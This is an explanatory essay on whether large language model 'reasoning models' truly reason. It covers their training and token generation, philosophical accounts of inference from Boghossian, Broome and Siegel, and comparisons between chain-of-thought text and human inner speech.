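# Whether Large Language Models Genuinely Reason

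## What the question means and how a reasoning model works

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Since 2024 the leading developers have also built what they call reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the name is accurate. Some think these models reason in much the same sense as a person working through a proof, while others think they produce text in the style of reasoning and get their correct answers some other way.

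By 2026, both sides of the debate had striking evidence. In 2025, researchers at Apple published a critique called "The Illusion of Thinking", in which, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. In May 2026, a model was credited with refuting the "unit distance" conjecture in geometry, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The two results concern models of different generations, so they do not strictly contradict each other. They also answer different questions, which partly explains why they seem to conflict. Separating those questions requires some idea of what a reasoning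 model does.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program adjusts them slightly, over millions or billions of examples, so as to reduce a measure of error. For a language model, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the task is to estimate the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it:

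P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a trained model gives a high probability to "be". The right answer is the next word in the text, so no human has to label anything, and developers can train on trillions of words.

Most current models share a design called the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which at the start is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then updates the vectors through an operation called attention, which mixes into each token's vector information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to those that matter in the context. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy," the vector for "it" can take up information from "class" as the sentence passes through the layers. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. One head may link verbs to their subjects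 while another links pronouns to the words they refer to. The network then uses the last vector in the sequence to compute its probabilities for the next token.

Training on raw text, or pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on example prompts paired with good responses and then on human rankings of its own responses.

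The fact that an LLM is trained to predict tokens does not show that it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. Many people make this inference, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They overlook the later training, which optimizes the model for things other than prediction, and they treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what it does. Natural selection favored whatever left more offspring, but it does not follow that people only reproduce. Rejecting the inference removes a quick argument against reasoning in LLMs without showing that they reason. We still have to find out what a trained network does with its vectors.

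Early LLMs usually answered immediately and did poorly on problems with several steps. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives this example: John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years. How old is John now? A base model may answer 20 because it has connected "twice" with "10". The correct answer is 14, since Mary is now 7.

In 2022 researchers found that chain-of-thought prompting improves a model's answers to simple problems in logic and arithmetic without changing its weights. The user puts a few worked solutions into the prompt, or just adds an instruction such as "think step by step", and the model writes intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before its answer.

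OpenAI's o1, which the company released in preview in September 2024, made the intermediate text an object of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1. The main method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model receives a problem, writes a chain of thought and an answer, and an automatic check compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code if the task was to write a program. A correct result earns a reward. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to raise the expected reward:

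J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where the model with weights θ generates y in response to x

Here x is the problem, y is everything the model writes, and R is the reward. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, with a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful attempt scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and the tokens of the failures less probable.

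This kind of reward applies to the whole attempt, so if a successful attempt contains a harmless mistake, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest. Xiao and Zhu discuss this as the credit assignment problem and describe a remedy, process supervision, in which a checker (often another trained model) scores every step. Even so, training by reward has had large effects. According to Xiao and Zhu, o1 and R1 try different approaches, double-check their steps and correct mistakes without being prompted.

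"Reasoning model" thus began as a name for products made in a certain way, and researchers soon used "large reasoning model" as well. In 2024, writers on AI often put "reasoning" in quotation marks. Two years later, the Quanta Magazine essay raised the worry that the marks now looked churlish. The category has also become less distinct. In February 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as its last model without a built-in chain of thought, and with GPT-5 it introduced a router that chooses a model based on the request's difficulty.

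### One answer, token by token

Xiao and Zhu include a training example that is short enough to follow all the way through: what is 15% of 80?

Software cuts the question into tokens, and the network turns these into vectors and runs them through all its layers once. This single run is a forward pass. Out of it comes a score u for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

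P(a) = exp(uₐ / T) / Σ_b exp(u_b / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would be drawn 88% of the time at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to different chains of thought on different runs, and a developer can collect several attempts at one problem for training.

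A reasoning model has learned to begin its response with a special token that marks the start of its working. The software adds that token to the end of the question and runs the whole sequence through the network again to produce the next token, and this process repeats. If the question asks for 15% of 80, after some dozens of passes the sequence contains the statement that 10% of 80 is 8. When the model reaches the remaining 5%, the 8 is already in its input, and halving 8 is easier to get right than calculating 15% of 80 directly. The model writes 4, then 8 + 4 = 12. It then produces another special token to close the working, writes that the answer is 12, and produces a token that ends the response.

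The weights do not change while the model generates text, so whatever it works out about the question exists only in the growing text and in the vectors the network computes from it. Each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Generating more text adds more passes. Millière and Buckner cite formal results according to which a model that generates a chain of thought can solve inherently serial problems that no single pass can solve. In principle, then, the intermediate text can contribute to the computation. Whether a given chain reports what actually produced the answer is a separate question, known as faithfulness.

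Users seldom see a reasoning model's working in full. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. Developers can also add software that runs the model many times and takes the majority answer, or that uses a proof checker to test its output. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that such software is one straightforward reason the best systems work. A correct answer from such a system is evidence about the whole system, and only indirectly about the model.

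### Four questions in one word

When people ask whether such a machine reasons, they may be asking whether its answers are good. They may be asking whether it reaches those answers by inference, moving from some thoughts to another because the earlier ones are reasons for the later one, or because it takes them to be. They may be asking whether its ability carries over to unfamiliar problems and other subjects. Or they may be asking whether there is a thinker doing the reasoning.

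The puzzle about John and Mary shows how the answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a stored list, a small equation-solving program and a ten-year-old girl each answer it with 14. The list holds thousands of age puzzles with their solutions, including this one. It is a small version of the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. The list's answer is correct, but looking it up involved no inference. The equation-solving program turns sentences of this one form into algebra. It applies the same rule whatever the ages are, which on some accounts is enough for inference, but it cannot solve a puzzle about trains, and hardly anyone would say that it thinks. For the girl, the answer to every question is yes, because she drew the conclusion from the premises, can solve the train puzzle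 too, and did the thinking herself.

A reasoning model also says 14. That settles the question of whether the answer is good, for this puzzle, and leaves the rest open.

A right answer shows little about whether a system reasoned. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates reasoning from memorization, which it defines as near-exact retrieval of a sequence of tokens the system has seen before. It gives an example from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions, that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Although the subject is logic, anyone who remembers the phrase "appeal to ignorance" can answer without drawing an inference. Wrong answers are also unreliable evidence. Millière and Buckner apply cognitive scientists' distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying ability. A system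 can pass for the wrong reasons or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as when a person who understands long division loses track of a digit.

It is disputed whether inference requires a thinker. On the demanding philosophical accounts that Millière and Buckner survey, reasoning requires a subject who changes her mind because she appreciates that one thing supports another. If that is right, a system without such a subject makes no inferences, however good its proofs are. Other philosophers and cognitive scientists think these accounts are too intellectual because they exclude unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. They define inference by the kind of processing involved, so on their view a network could make inferences without containing a thinker.

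When these questions are separated, the Erdős result and the Apple study seem less contradictory. The proof is excellent evidence that some answers are good. The collapse on puzzles was evidence about how far those models' ability extended, and perhaps about the process behind it. Neither is strong evidence about whether there is a thinker.

### What a name can establish

Computer scientists were discussing misleading names long before LLMs. Drew McDermott's 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" criticized the habit of naming parts of a program after the mental abilities they were meant to have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to Paine (2009), in a blog post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the paper aimed to keep the field credible by ending mistakes that come from sloppy thinking. In a passage that Mitchell (2021)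 quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

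*Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) takes another example from the same paper. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label is renamed G1073, the program works exactly as before, because it never used the meaning of the English words. But it no longer seems to know anything about happiness, since that impression came from the reader's understanding of those words.

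Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. After machines outscored people on the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, though the test covered a narrow version of the skill and machines could earn many of the points through statistical shortcuts. Her low estimate of what machines could do reflects the machines of 2021, when she was writing, but her point about names does not depend on that estimate.

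"Reasoning model" can be treated the same way. It could be renamed "G0034 model", defined as an LLM whose developers have adjusted its weights, by rewarding correct answers, so that it writes a long intermediate text before the final one. This definition describes how the system was made without claiming that it makes inferences, so anyone who claims that it does has to provide evidence. Dismissive names such as "autocomplete" and "pattern matcher" should be avoided too, because they also assume an answer to the question. McDermott counted the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", which allows for the possibility that G0034 does carry out some part of reasoning.

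Definitions, like names, can presuppose an answer. Xiao and Zhu define reasoning, for an LLM, as the ability to generate a coherent sequence of intermediate steps that reaches a final answer. By that definition, o1 reasons. The stricter definition in the Quanta Magazine essay requires the steps to follow logically from one another and the conclusion to be sound. The demanding philosophers require someone who sees that the steps follow. People who hold these different views could agree on every fact about how a model works and still disagree about whether it reasons.

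## What makes a train of thought an inference

Ana is walking to a shop. She knows that if the shop is open, the light is on. She sees that the light is off and concludes that the shop is closed. This is an inference, because the first two beliefs are her reasons for the third. The dark window might also have reminded Ana that she needs lightbulbs, but that would not be an inference, because the dark window gives her no reason to think she needs them. An account of inference has to explain this difference. Some philosophers' accounts imply that no machine can make inferences, while others seem to imply that even a pocket calculator can.

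### Implication and inference

The sentences about the shop also make up an argument, which is easy to confuse with what Ana does. The philosopher Gilbert Harman separated the two in his 1986 book *Change in View*. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) explains that an argument is a set of propositions, some premises and one a conclusion, whereas an inference is a movement of thought. Ana's premises imply her conclusion, meaning that if they are true it cannot be false, and this would hold even if nobody ever thought about the shop. Her inference happens in her mind at a particular time and is what Harman called a "reasoned change in view". Boghossian (2012), in *What is Inference?*, takes this to mean that a person starts with some beliefs and, after reasoning, adds new ones, gives up old ones, or both.

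Ana cannot tell from implication alone which change to make to her beliefs. If she looks through the window and sees customers at the till, her premises still imply that the shop is closed, but she would be foolish to believe it. She should instead give up her belief that the light is always on when the shop is open, since the bulb may have blown. Her premises also imply that the shop is closed or the moon is made of cheese, which she has no reason to infer. Other implications are too distant to reach in one step. Boghossian's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which he says follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Nobody could reasonably infer the theorem directly from the axioms.

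When a proof checker confirms that each line of a model's proof follows from earlier lines, it establishes that the argument is valid, but not how the model got from one line to the next.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, thinks Ana must meet what he calls the taking condition. She has to take her premises to support her conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason. Susanna Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, finds the idea in the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgment because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian's version is looser, to allow for inferences from false premises and from premises that give no real support.

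Boghossian's main argument is that, without the condition, nothing separates inference from association. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but the man does not base his belief about suffering on his having fun, and it would be odd to accuse him of arguing badly. Ana, by contrast, makes the unlit lamp her reason for thinking the shop closed. We can ask whether it is a good reason and hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. Boghossian holds that responsibility requires control. Nobody blames a person for digesting badly, because she does not control her digestion. He therefore treats inference as a mental action aimed at working out what one has reason to believe.

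Siegel doubts that the depressive is a clear case of association. She thinks that in many natural versions of the story he does make an inference, perhaps from the thought that his having fun is an anomaly.

A more common complaint is that ordinary inference feels nothing like what Boghossian describes. He accepts that inference varies. In fully explicit reasoning, which he labels 2.0, Ana would ask herself what follows from the light's being off, notice that her premises support a conclusion, perhaps consider whether that conclusion is too implausible to accept, and then judge. In everyday inference (1.5), she glances at the window and turns around. A lower level (1.25) covers the inferences of children who may not even be capable of the thought that one thing supports another. In his example, which has the same logical form as Ana's, Jack sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks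 that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that she is behind another one.

Boghossian answers that quick reasoners tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions. Similarly, someone who has learned the steps for starting up a phone later follows them while thinking about other things, and recalls them if something goes wrong. He also points out that "so" is always appropriate before the conclusion of an inference, however quick. And a tacit taking would explain why it would be very strange for Ana to infer that the shop is closed while judging that the dark window is no evidence of it.

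The phone comparison suits people who once followed a rule deliberately, but Jack did not learn to look behind trees that way. For children, Boghossian has to rely on their grasp of ideas like "so" and "follows from". He conjectures that they have this grasp by age three or four, but admits that he does not know the research.

### Carroll's regress

Even for the most deliberate reasoner, the taking condition threatens to start an infinite regress. Lewis Carroll published the problem in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll's example came from geometry, but the shop works just as well. The tortoise accepts two premises:

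A. If the shop is open, the light is on.

B. The light is off.

Achilles wants the tortoise to accept a conclusion:

Z. The shop is closed.

The tortoise replies that it accepts A and B but does not yet accept that, if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept that as well, and it agrees:

C. If A and B are true, Z is true.

Now the tortoise has three premises, and it can ask why it should accept Z on the basis of those three. Achilles needs another:

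D. If A, B and C are true, Z is true.

The tortoise accepts D too, and asks the same question about all four premises. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise never has to accept Z. According to *Inferential Seemings*, a natural lesson is that appreciating that A and B support Z should not add C as a premise of the inference.

Suppose Ana cannot infer Z until she has judged that A and B support it. That judgment is C, or something very like it. She still has to get from A, B and C to Z. If this last move is also an inference, she must first judge that A, B and C support Z, and so on without end. The problem remains even if we don't call the extra judgment a premise, because we must still explain how it leads her to Z without appealing to another inference.

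Boghossian once thought the problem insoluble but now thinks he can solve it. He asks separately how Ana comes to take her premises to support her conclusion and how this leads her to draw it. If she needed an inference to take them that way, she would also have to take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion. He replies that in basic cases she simply has a vivid intellectual impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. To explain how taking leads to the conclusion, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls each stroke without the player having to infer anything from it.

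The tennis reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for the taking condition. If a general state can guide a stroke without any inference, perhaps a general way of reasoning can take Ana from A and B to Z without a judgment about support. Crispin Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, concluded that the condition should be dropped. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the inferential knowledge we ordinarily take ourselves to have, though he does not claim that it is incoherent. Kietzmann (2018) rejects several attempts to rescue the condition, including one that treats inferring as a kind of rule-following, and proposes a different account of taking.

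### Less demanding accounts

John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that following a rule is what makes a process reasoning. He reserves the word "inference" for the logical relation and calls the mental process "reasoning", but he and Boghossian are writing about the same process. In Broome's account, Ana operates on the contents of her beliefs by a rule, which might be:

from "if p then q" and "not q", derive "not p"

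Here p is "the shop is open" and q is "the light is on". Broome explains in *Practical Reasoning and Inference* that she need not know what the rule is, just as people speak grammatically without knowing the rules of grammar. The rule can even be a bad one. Someone who believes A, sees the light on and concludes that the shop is open has still reasoned, even though the inference is a fallacy, since a cleaner may have left the light on.

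Ana does not reason from the rule, so the tortoise cannot add it to her premises. She has a disposition to operate on A and B in a certain way, and exercising it leads her to Z. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, is willing to describe this disposition as an implicit belief that the premises imply the conclusion, but he denies that its being such a belief is what makes the process reasoning. He points out that human beings have the right to vote and are bipeds, but being a biped is not what gives anyone the vote.

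Broome then has to distinguish following a rule from just behaving in accordance with one. He imagines a pupil who answers "1004" to the question "1000 + 2?" The pupil may think that addition does not apply above 1000 and pick a number at random. Or he may think that arithmetic determines the answer and that he has found it. In the second case the answer seems right to him, which for Broome means he recognizes that it could be wrong and that checking would make sense. There must also be a difference between what seems right to the pupil on one occasion and what is right by his own rule. For Broome, this difference depends on what would happen if the pupil repeated the calculation several times. The answer that would come up frequently compared with others is right by his rule, and an occasional different answer is a slip. If no stable answer would emerge, the pupil has no standard by which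 an answer could be right or wrong.

Siegel challenges a different assumption, that people who infer can become aware of why they reached their conclusion. You might be waiting in line at a post office when it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expressions and how she handles the packages, but you could not identify these as your grounds. Siegel holds that a belief that depends on its grounds in this way is the product of an inference, whether the grounds are good or poor. Ana might similarly feel sure that the shop is closed without realizing that she concluded this from the light.

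Defenders of the taking condition could reply that Ana at least senses that something about the shop supports her conclusion. Siegel answers this kind of reply by saying that the specific features cause the conclusion, and the vague sense that such features exist does not explain it. The defenders might instead suppose that Ana makes a specific judgment about the light but can never become aware of that judgment. Siegel finds it hard to say what this would add to the fact that Ana responded to the light.

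Siegel proposes that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, which she explains mainly by contrast. After searching three rooms for a passport, one person may conclude from what she found that it is nowhere in the house. Another may search the same rooms and have the same belief pop into her head, unconnected to the search. Siegel calls the second case mere "mental jogging", a term she adapts from Broome. A person also isn't inferring when one silent sentence leads to another because they rhyme. Siegel doubts, however, that responding to evidence can be explained in terms of any other psychological notion. Her account doesn't require a thinker to judge beforehand that the premises support the conclusion, so it avoids Carroll's regress, but it gives an outside observer little to look for.

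Cognitive scientists and philosophers who work with them are often more specific about the processing. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on their particular contents and computations that apply the same procedure to any contents. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is an example of the first, and applying Ana's rule is an example of the second. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require more for a basic inference, including representations with a sentence-like structure and a logical rule that tends to preserve truth. Cameron Buckner proposes a looser standard, meant to accommodate animals, under which comparing a situation with similar ones can count as inference. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), which draws on Siegel's work, argues more broadly that philosophical treatments of inference are out of touch with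 successful scientific practice.

### A dog, a lucky guess, a calculator and a table

In an ancient story credited to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog tracking an animal reaches a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the animal took one of the three paths and didn't take either of the first two, so it must have taken the third.

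Boghossian finds it hard to see how animals could make inferences in his sense, which requires that the thinker could have done otherwise. He is also reluctant to rely much on claims about minds we understand so poorly. For the less demanding accounts, it matters why the dog took the third path without sniffing it. It may have eliminated the other two, or it may just have a habit of running on after two failures. A junction with four paths would help to tell which. After two failures, a dog that eliminates possibilities should sniff again because two paths remain, while a dog with the habit would run down the next one. On Broome's account, the dog would also have to treat its choice as something that could be wrong. It would be some evidence of this if the dog stopped when it found no scent on the third path and went back to check the others.

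A person can also reach the right answer by luck. If a man tosses a coin and announces that the shop is closed, he has not inferred anything, even if he is right. Another man believes that the light is off whenever the shop is closed, sees that it is off, and correctly concludes that the shop is closed. His reasoning is fallacious, because an open shop can have a blown bulb. Broome would still count it as reasoning. So could Boghossian, who says in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019) that he wants to understand inference even when it is unjustified. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard may exclude it, since the man's rule does not preserve truth. His one answer does not show how he reached it, so someone would have to test him on an open shop with a blown bulb to detect the fallacy.

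A pocket calculator gives 1002 for 1000 + 2 and applies the same procedure to any other numbers it can hold, so it performs computations of Shea's general sort. Boghossian excludes it because we do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. The calculator does not follow a rule by Broome's standard either, because no answer seems right to it and it has no notion that an answer might be wrong. Someone who thinks general computation is enough for inference could accept that calculators make very simple inferences. That position is consistent, but it would make the discovery that a language model makes inferences much less interesting.

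Ned Block's 1981 lookup machine is a harder case for anyone who wants to judge reasoning by behavior. Block offered it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. One entry in the lookup machine's table would contain Ana's premises, the question of whether the shop is open, and the reply that it is not. Changing the shop to a bakery or reordering the premises would require another entry. If someone had typed "yes" in one of these entries by mistake, the machine would give that answer, and its other answers would stay the same. Broome's account excludes the machine because the machine follows a rule for matching strings of letters, and Broome thinks reasoning operates on meanings, not on the symbols that represent them.

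Good behavior therefore does not guarantee inference, but it can be strong evidence against lookup, because the table would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of 100 tokens. Even if only one string in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, there would be about 10¹⁷⁰ to store, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorize some passages word for word, but that they can memorize only a limited amount and also produce text that was not in their training data. So these models are not Block's machine, but they might still get their answers by blending stored examples, which his argument does not address.

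### What to look for in a language model

In the abstract of *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Buckner compares how engineers and philosophers approach the question. According to the abstract, research on faithfulness has largely treated faithfulness as a matter of which outputs follow which inputs, and has rarely tried to define reasoning. Philosophers have concentrated on the internal connections between evidence and conclusion, and on a thinker who draws the conclusion because of how they construe the evidence. Buckner warns that philosophers risk "overintellectualizing inference", but recommends their richer notion to engineers who want to build agents that are better at judging how far to trust their own conclusions.

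The abstract does not name the speaker, who was almost certainly Buckner. ICML's *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), the program of a workshop held in Seoul on July 11, lists him as an invited speaker. The abstract of his *Chains-of-Thought, Inner Speech, and Artificial Epistemic Agency* (2026), a talk announced for July 20, opens with the same sentence.

The hard cases support both of his complaints. Block's machine shows why inputs and outputs alone cannot define inference, and Jack's search for Jill shows how easily a philosopher can demand too much of it. Suppose a language model reads Ana's premises and answers that the shop is closed. What else would have to be true of the model for its answer to be an inference?

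The computational accounts are the easiest to test. Researchers would need to find a procedure in the network that works the same way whatever the premises are about. They could replace the shop and the light with invented words and see whether the answers still follow. They could also use a method that Millière and Buckner describe, which is to train a probe, a simple program that reads a particular piece of information from the model's vectors, and then alter the vectors to see whether the model uses that information. If they changed the internal record of the light from off to on, the model should stop concluding that the shop is closed, but it should not conclude that the shop is open, because that does not follow. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have found a procedure of this sort in a transformer trained on symbolic programs, although it is less clear whether models trained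 on ordinary text rely on one.

The same experiments help test whether a model meets Siegel's requirement that a reasoner respond to the information in the premises and not just to the words. Changing "off" to "on" alters the information but few of the words, while a paraphrase changes the words and keeps the information. Siegel does not require reasoners to know what they are responding to, so a model could give a false explanation of its answer and still have inferred it. But she also thinks an inference reflects well or badly on the rationality of whoever makes it. An experiment can show that the answer depends on a premise without showing that the model has any rationality to assess.

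For Broome, the model would have to follow a rule and be able to treat its answer as possibly wrong. Developers can run the puzzle many times and see whether one answer comes up much more often than the others, but consistency is not enough, since a calculator is more consistent than any person. Reasoning models do correct themselves, but a model could learn to write "let me check" without checking anything. A better test would be to insert an error into its working and see whether the check finds it. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome also limits his account to conscious reasoning, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in a language model. He supposes that unconscious reasoning exists but leaves it aside.

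Boghossian's account is the most demanding. It requires a model to have beliefs, an aim, and a state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that state. The word "so" in a model's chain of thought is weak evidence of this, because the model has learned from human writing where the word belongs. Even beliefs are hard to detect. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes trained to tell which statements a model represents as true. On the negations of those statements, the probes did worse than chance. They were evidently detecting something other than truth, so they would be little help in finding out whether a model believes that the light is not on. The probes' failure does not show that models lack beliefs.

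With better tools, researchers might find an internal state that tracks whether premises support a conclusion, suppress it, and see whether the model still draws the conclusion. If it didn't, that would be evidence that the state functions as taking. It would not settle whether the model is responsible for its reasoning. Boghossian excludes machines partly because we do not hold them responsible, but people could start doing so without any change in the machines. They would then have to decide whether holding a model responsible was fair. On his view, that depends on whether the model had control over its reasoning and could have reasoned differently.

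## Chains of thought compared with human inner speech

A woman multiplying 48 by 7 in her head might say to herself, "Seven eights are fifty-six, carry the five. Seven fours are twenty-eight, and five is thirty-three. Three hundred and thirty-six." Philosophers and psychologists call silent talk of this kind, in a natural language, inner speech. Most people have it, though not everyone does, according to Gregory (2024), in *What inner speech is, and why philosophy is waking up to it*. A reasoning model's chain of thought reads much like a transcript of it, which suggests an argument that the model is reasoning too:

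1. People do some of their reasoning in inner speech, which is a series of sentences they produce themselves, each of which shapes the next.
2. A chain of thought has the features that make inner speech reasoning.
3. So a model that produces a chain of thought reasons.

The argument starts from a familiar example of reasoning instead of a definition. This helps because the definitions are disputed, but it doesn't avoid the dispute entirely. A man silently singing "Jingle Bells" also produces a series of sentences, each bringing on the next, yet he isn't reasoning. Unlike his, the woman's later sentences use results stated in the earlier ones. Boghossian would add that she takes the earlier sentences to support the later ones, and Broome that she follows a rule and could recognize a mistake. Anyone who defends the second premise has to say which of these features matter and then show that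 the model has them.

The first premise needs a defense, because the woman's sentences might only report a calculation done elsewhere in her mind.

### Children who talk to themselves

Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* opens with a passage from Plato's *Theaetetus* (189e–190a) in which Socrates defines thought as "the talk which the soul has with itself". The soul asks itself questions and answers them, affirming and denying, and when it reaches a decision it no longer doubts, it has an opinion. Plato's definition covers all thought, so a single wordless thought would refute it. The first premise is much easier to defend because it covers only some reasoning.

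The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky disagreed about where this inner talk comes from. Both noticed that young children talk aloud about what they are doing without caring whether anyone listens. Piaget called this egocentric speech and thought it was an immature attempt at conversation that dies out around age seven or eight. Vygotsky thought children use it to plan, and that at that age it goes silent and becomes inner speech.

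Vygotsky based this partly on the observation that children talk to themselves more when a task becomes harder. One child who wanted to draw in blue but couldn't find a blue pencil said that the red one would look blue if wetted, and went ahead with that plan. Another, aged five and a half, was drawing a streetcar when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken," picked up watercolors, and began to paint a streetcar that had been in an accident. Vygotsky thought the remark was clearly not just a byproduct of what the boy was doing.

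That seems too confident. The boy had seen the pencil break, which could have given him the idea even if he had said nothing. The published evidence is also thin. In a separate paper on inner speech, Gregory traces Vygotsky's reference for these experiments to an article of little more than a page that doesn't give the children's ages. Later researchers have generally found the development Vygotsky described, with complications. In a 2003 study that Gregory cites, Adam Winsler and Jack Naglieri gave a problem to participants aged 5 to 17. Whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% at age five to 28.2% at age nine, then declined.

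Gregory also points out that inner speech could replace the child's speech without being the same thing. The child really spoke, but adults may only imagine speaking, as they might imagine swimming. If so, a chain of thought is more like the child's speech than the adult's, since the model really produces the words, and in full. Adult inner speech is often less complete, ranging from sentences with a tone and an accent to abstract forms with hardly any sound, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Inner Speech*. This difference barely weakens the argument, because its first premise would be just as useful if it were about people who reason aloud.

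### The blue wall

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has proposed a more specific role for speech, which is to combine information from different mental systems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) explains, this role matters if the mind consists of systems that work largely in isolation, each on its own kind of information. Grammar lets a speaker combine words about any subject, so a sentence, spoken aloud or silently, can bring together the outputs of several systems. The sentence then goes back to those systems for further processing.

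Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) had already tested a similar idea on disoriented people in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*. An experimenter hid a ring of keys in one corner of a white room measuring 1.92 by 1.23 meters, with identical panels in the corners. The participant was then disoriented and had to find the keys. If the keys are in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner fits that description too, so the room's shape narrows the search to two corners. If blue cloth covers one of the short walls, the participant can identify the right corner, but only by combining the wall's color with the room's shape.

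In earlier studies, rats and children of 18 to 24 months searched the two corners equally often despite cues like the blue wall. Adults chose the correct corner. Among children aged five to seven, success correlated with the ability to produce phrases containing "left" and "right", but not with age, vocabulary size or nonverbal intelligence. This was only a correlation, so the researchers tried interfering with adults' use of language.

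Sixteen students searched four times in the room with the blue wall while repeating aloud, word by word, a recording of newspaper articles, a task called verbal shadowing. During this task they searched like the rats and the toddlers, but they found the right corner when they then searched four times without shadowing. Repeating a rhythm did not have this effect on another group. Other experiments showed that people who were shadowing still noticed and remembered both the color and the shape, but did not combine them. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that combining them depends on language. If they were right, a phrase like "left of the blue wall" makes a thought possible rather than only reporting one the person already has.

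The result has proved fragile. In the original experiment, the students always did the shadowing trials first, when the task was newest to them, and the experimenters told them only to try to notice something they would see happen. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the experiment with 38 students. They gave half of them a clear explanation and a practice trial, and varied the order of the conditions for that half.

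| Instructions | Correct searches out of 4, no shadowing | Correct searches out of 4, shadowing |
|---|---|---|
| Original, vague | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Explicit, with practice | 3.74 | 3.48 |

Someone who used only the shape of the room would average 2. With the vague instructions, shadowing made the students worse, though they still used the blue wall to some extent. With the explicit instructions, shadowing made no statistically significant difference. In a second experiment, students had to picture a block letter and say "yes" or "no" to questions about its corners. This task interfered with the search more than shadowing did, although it needs very little language.

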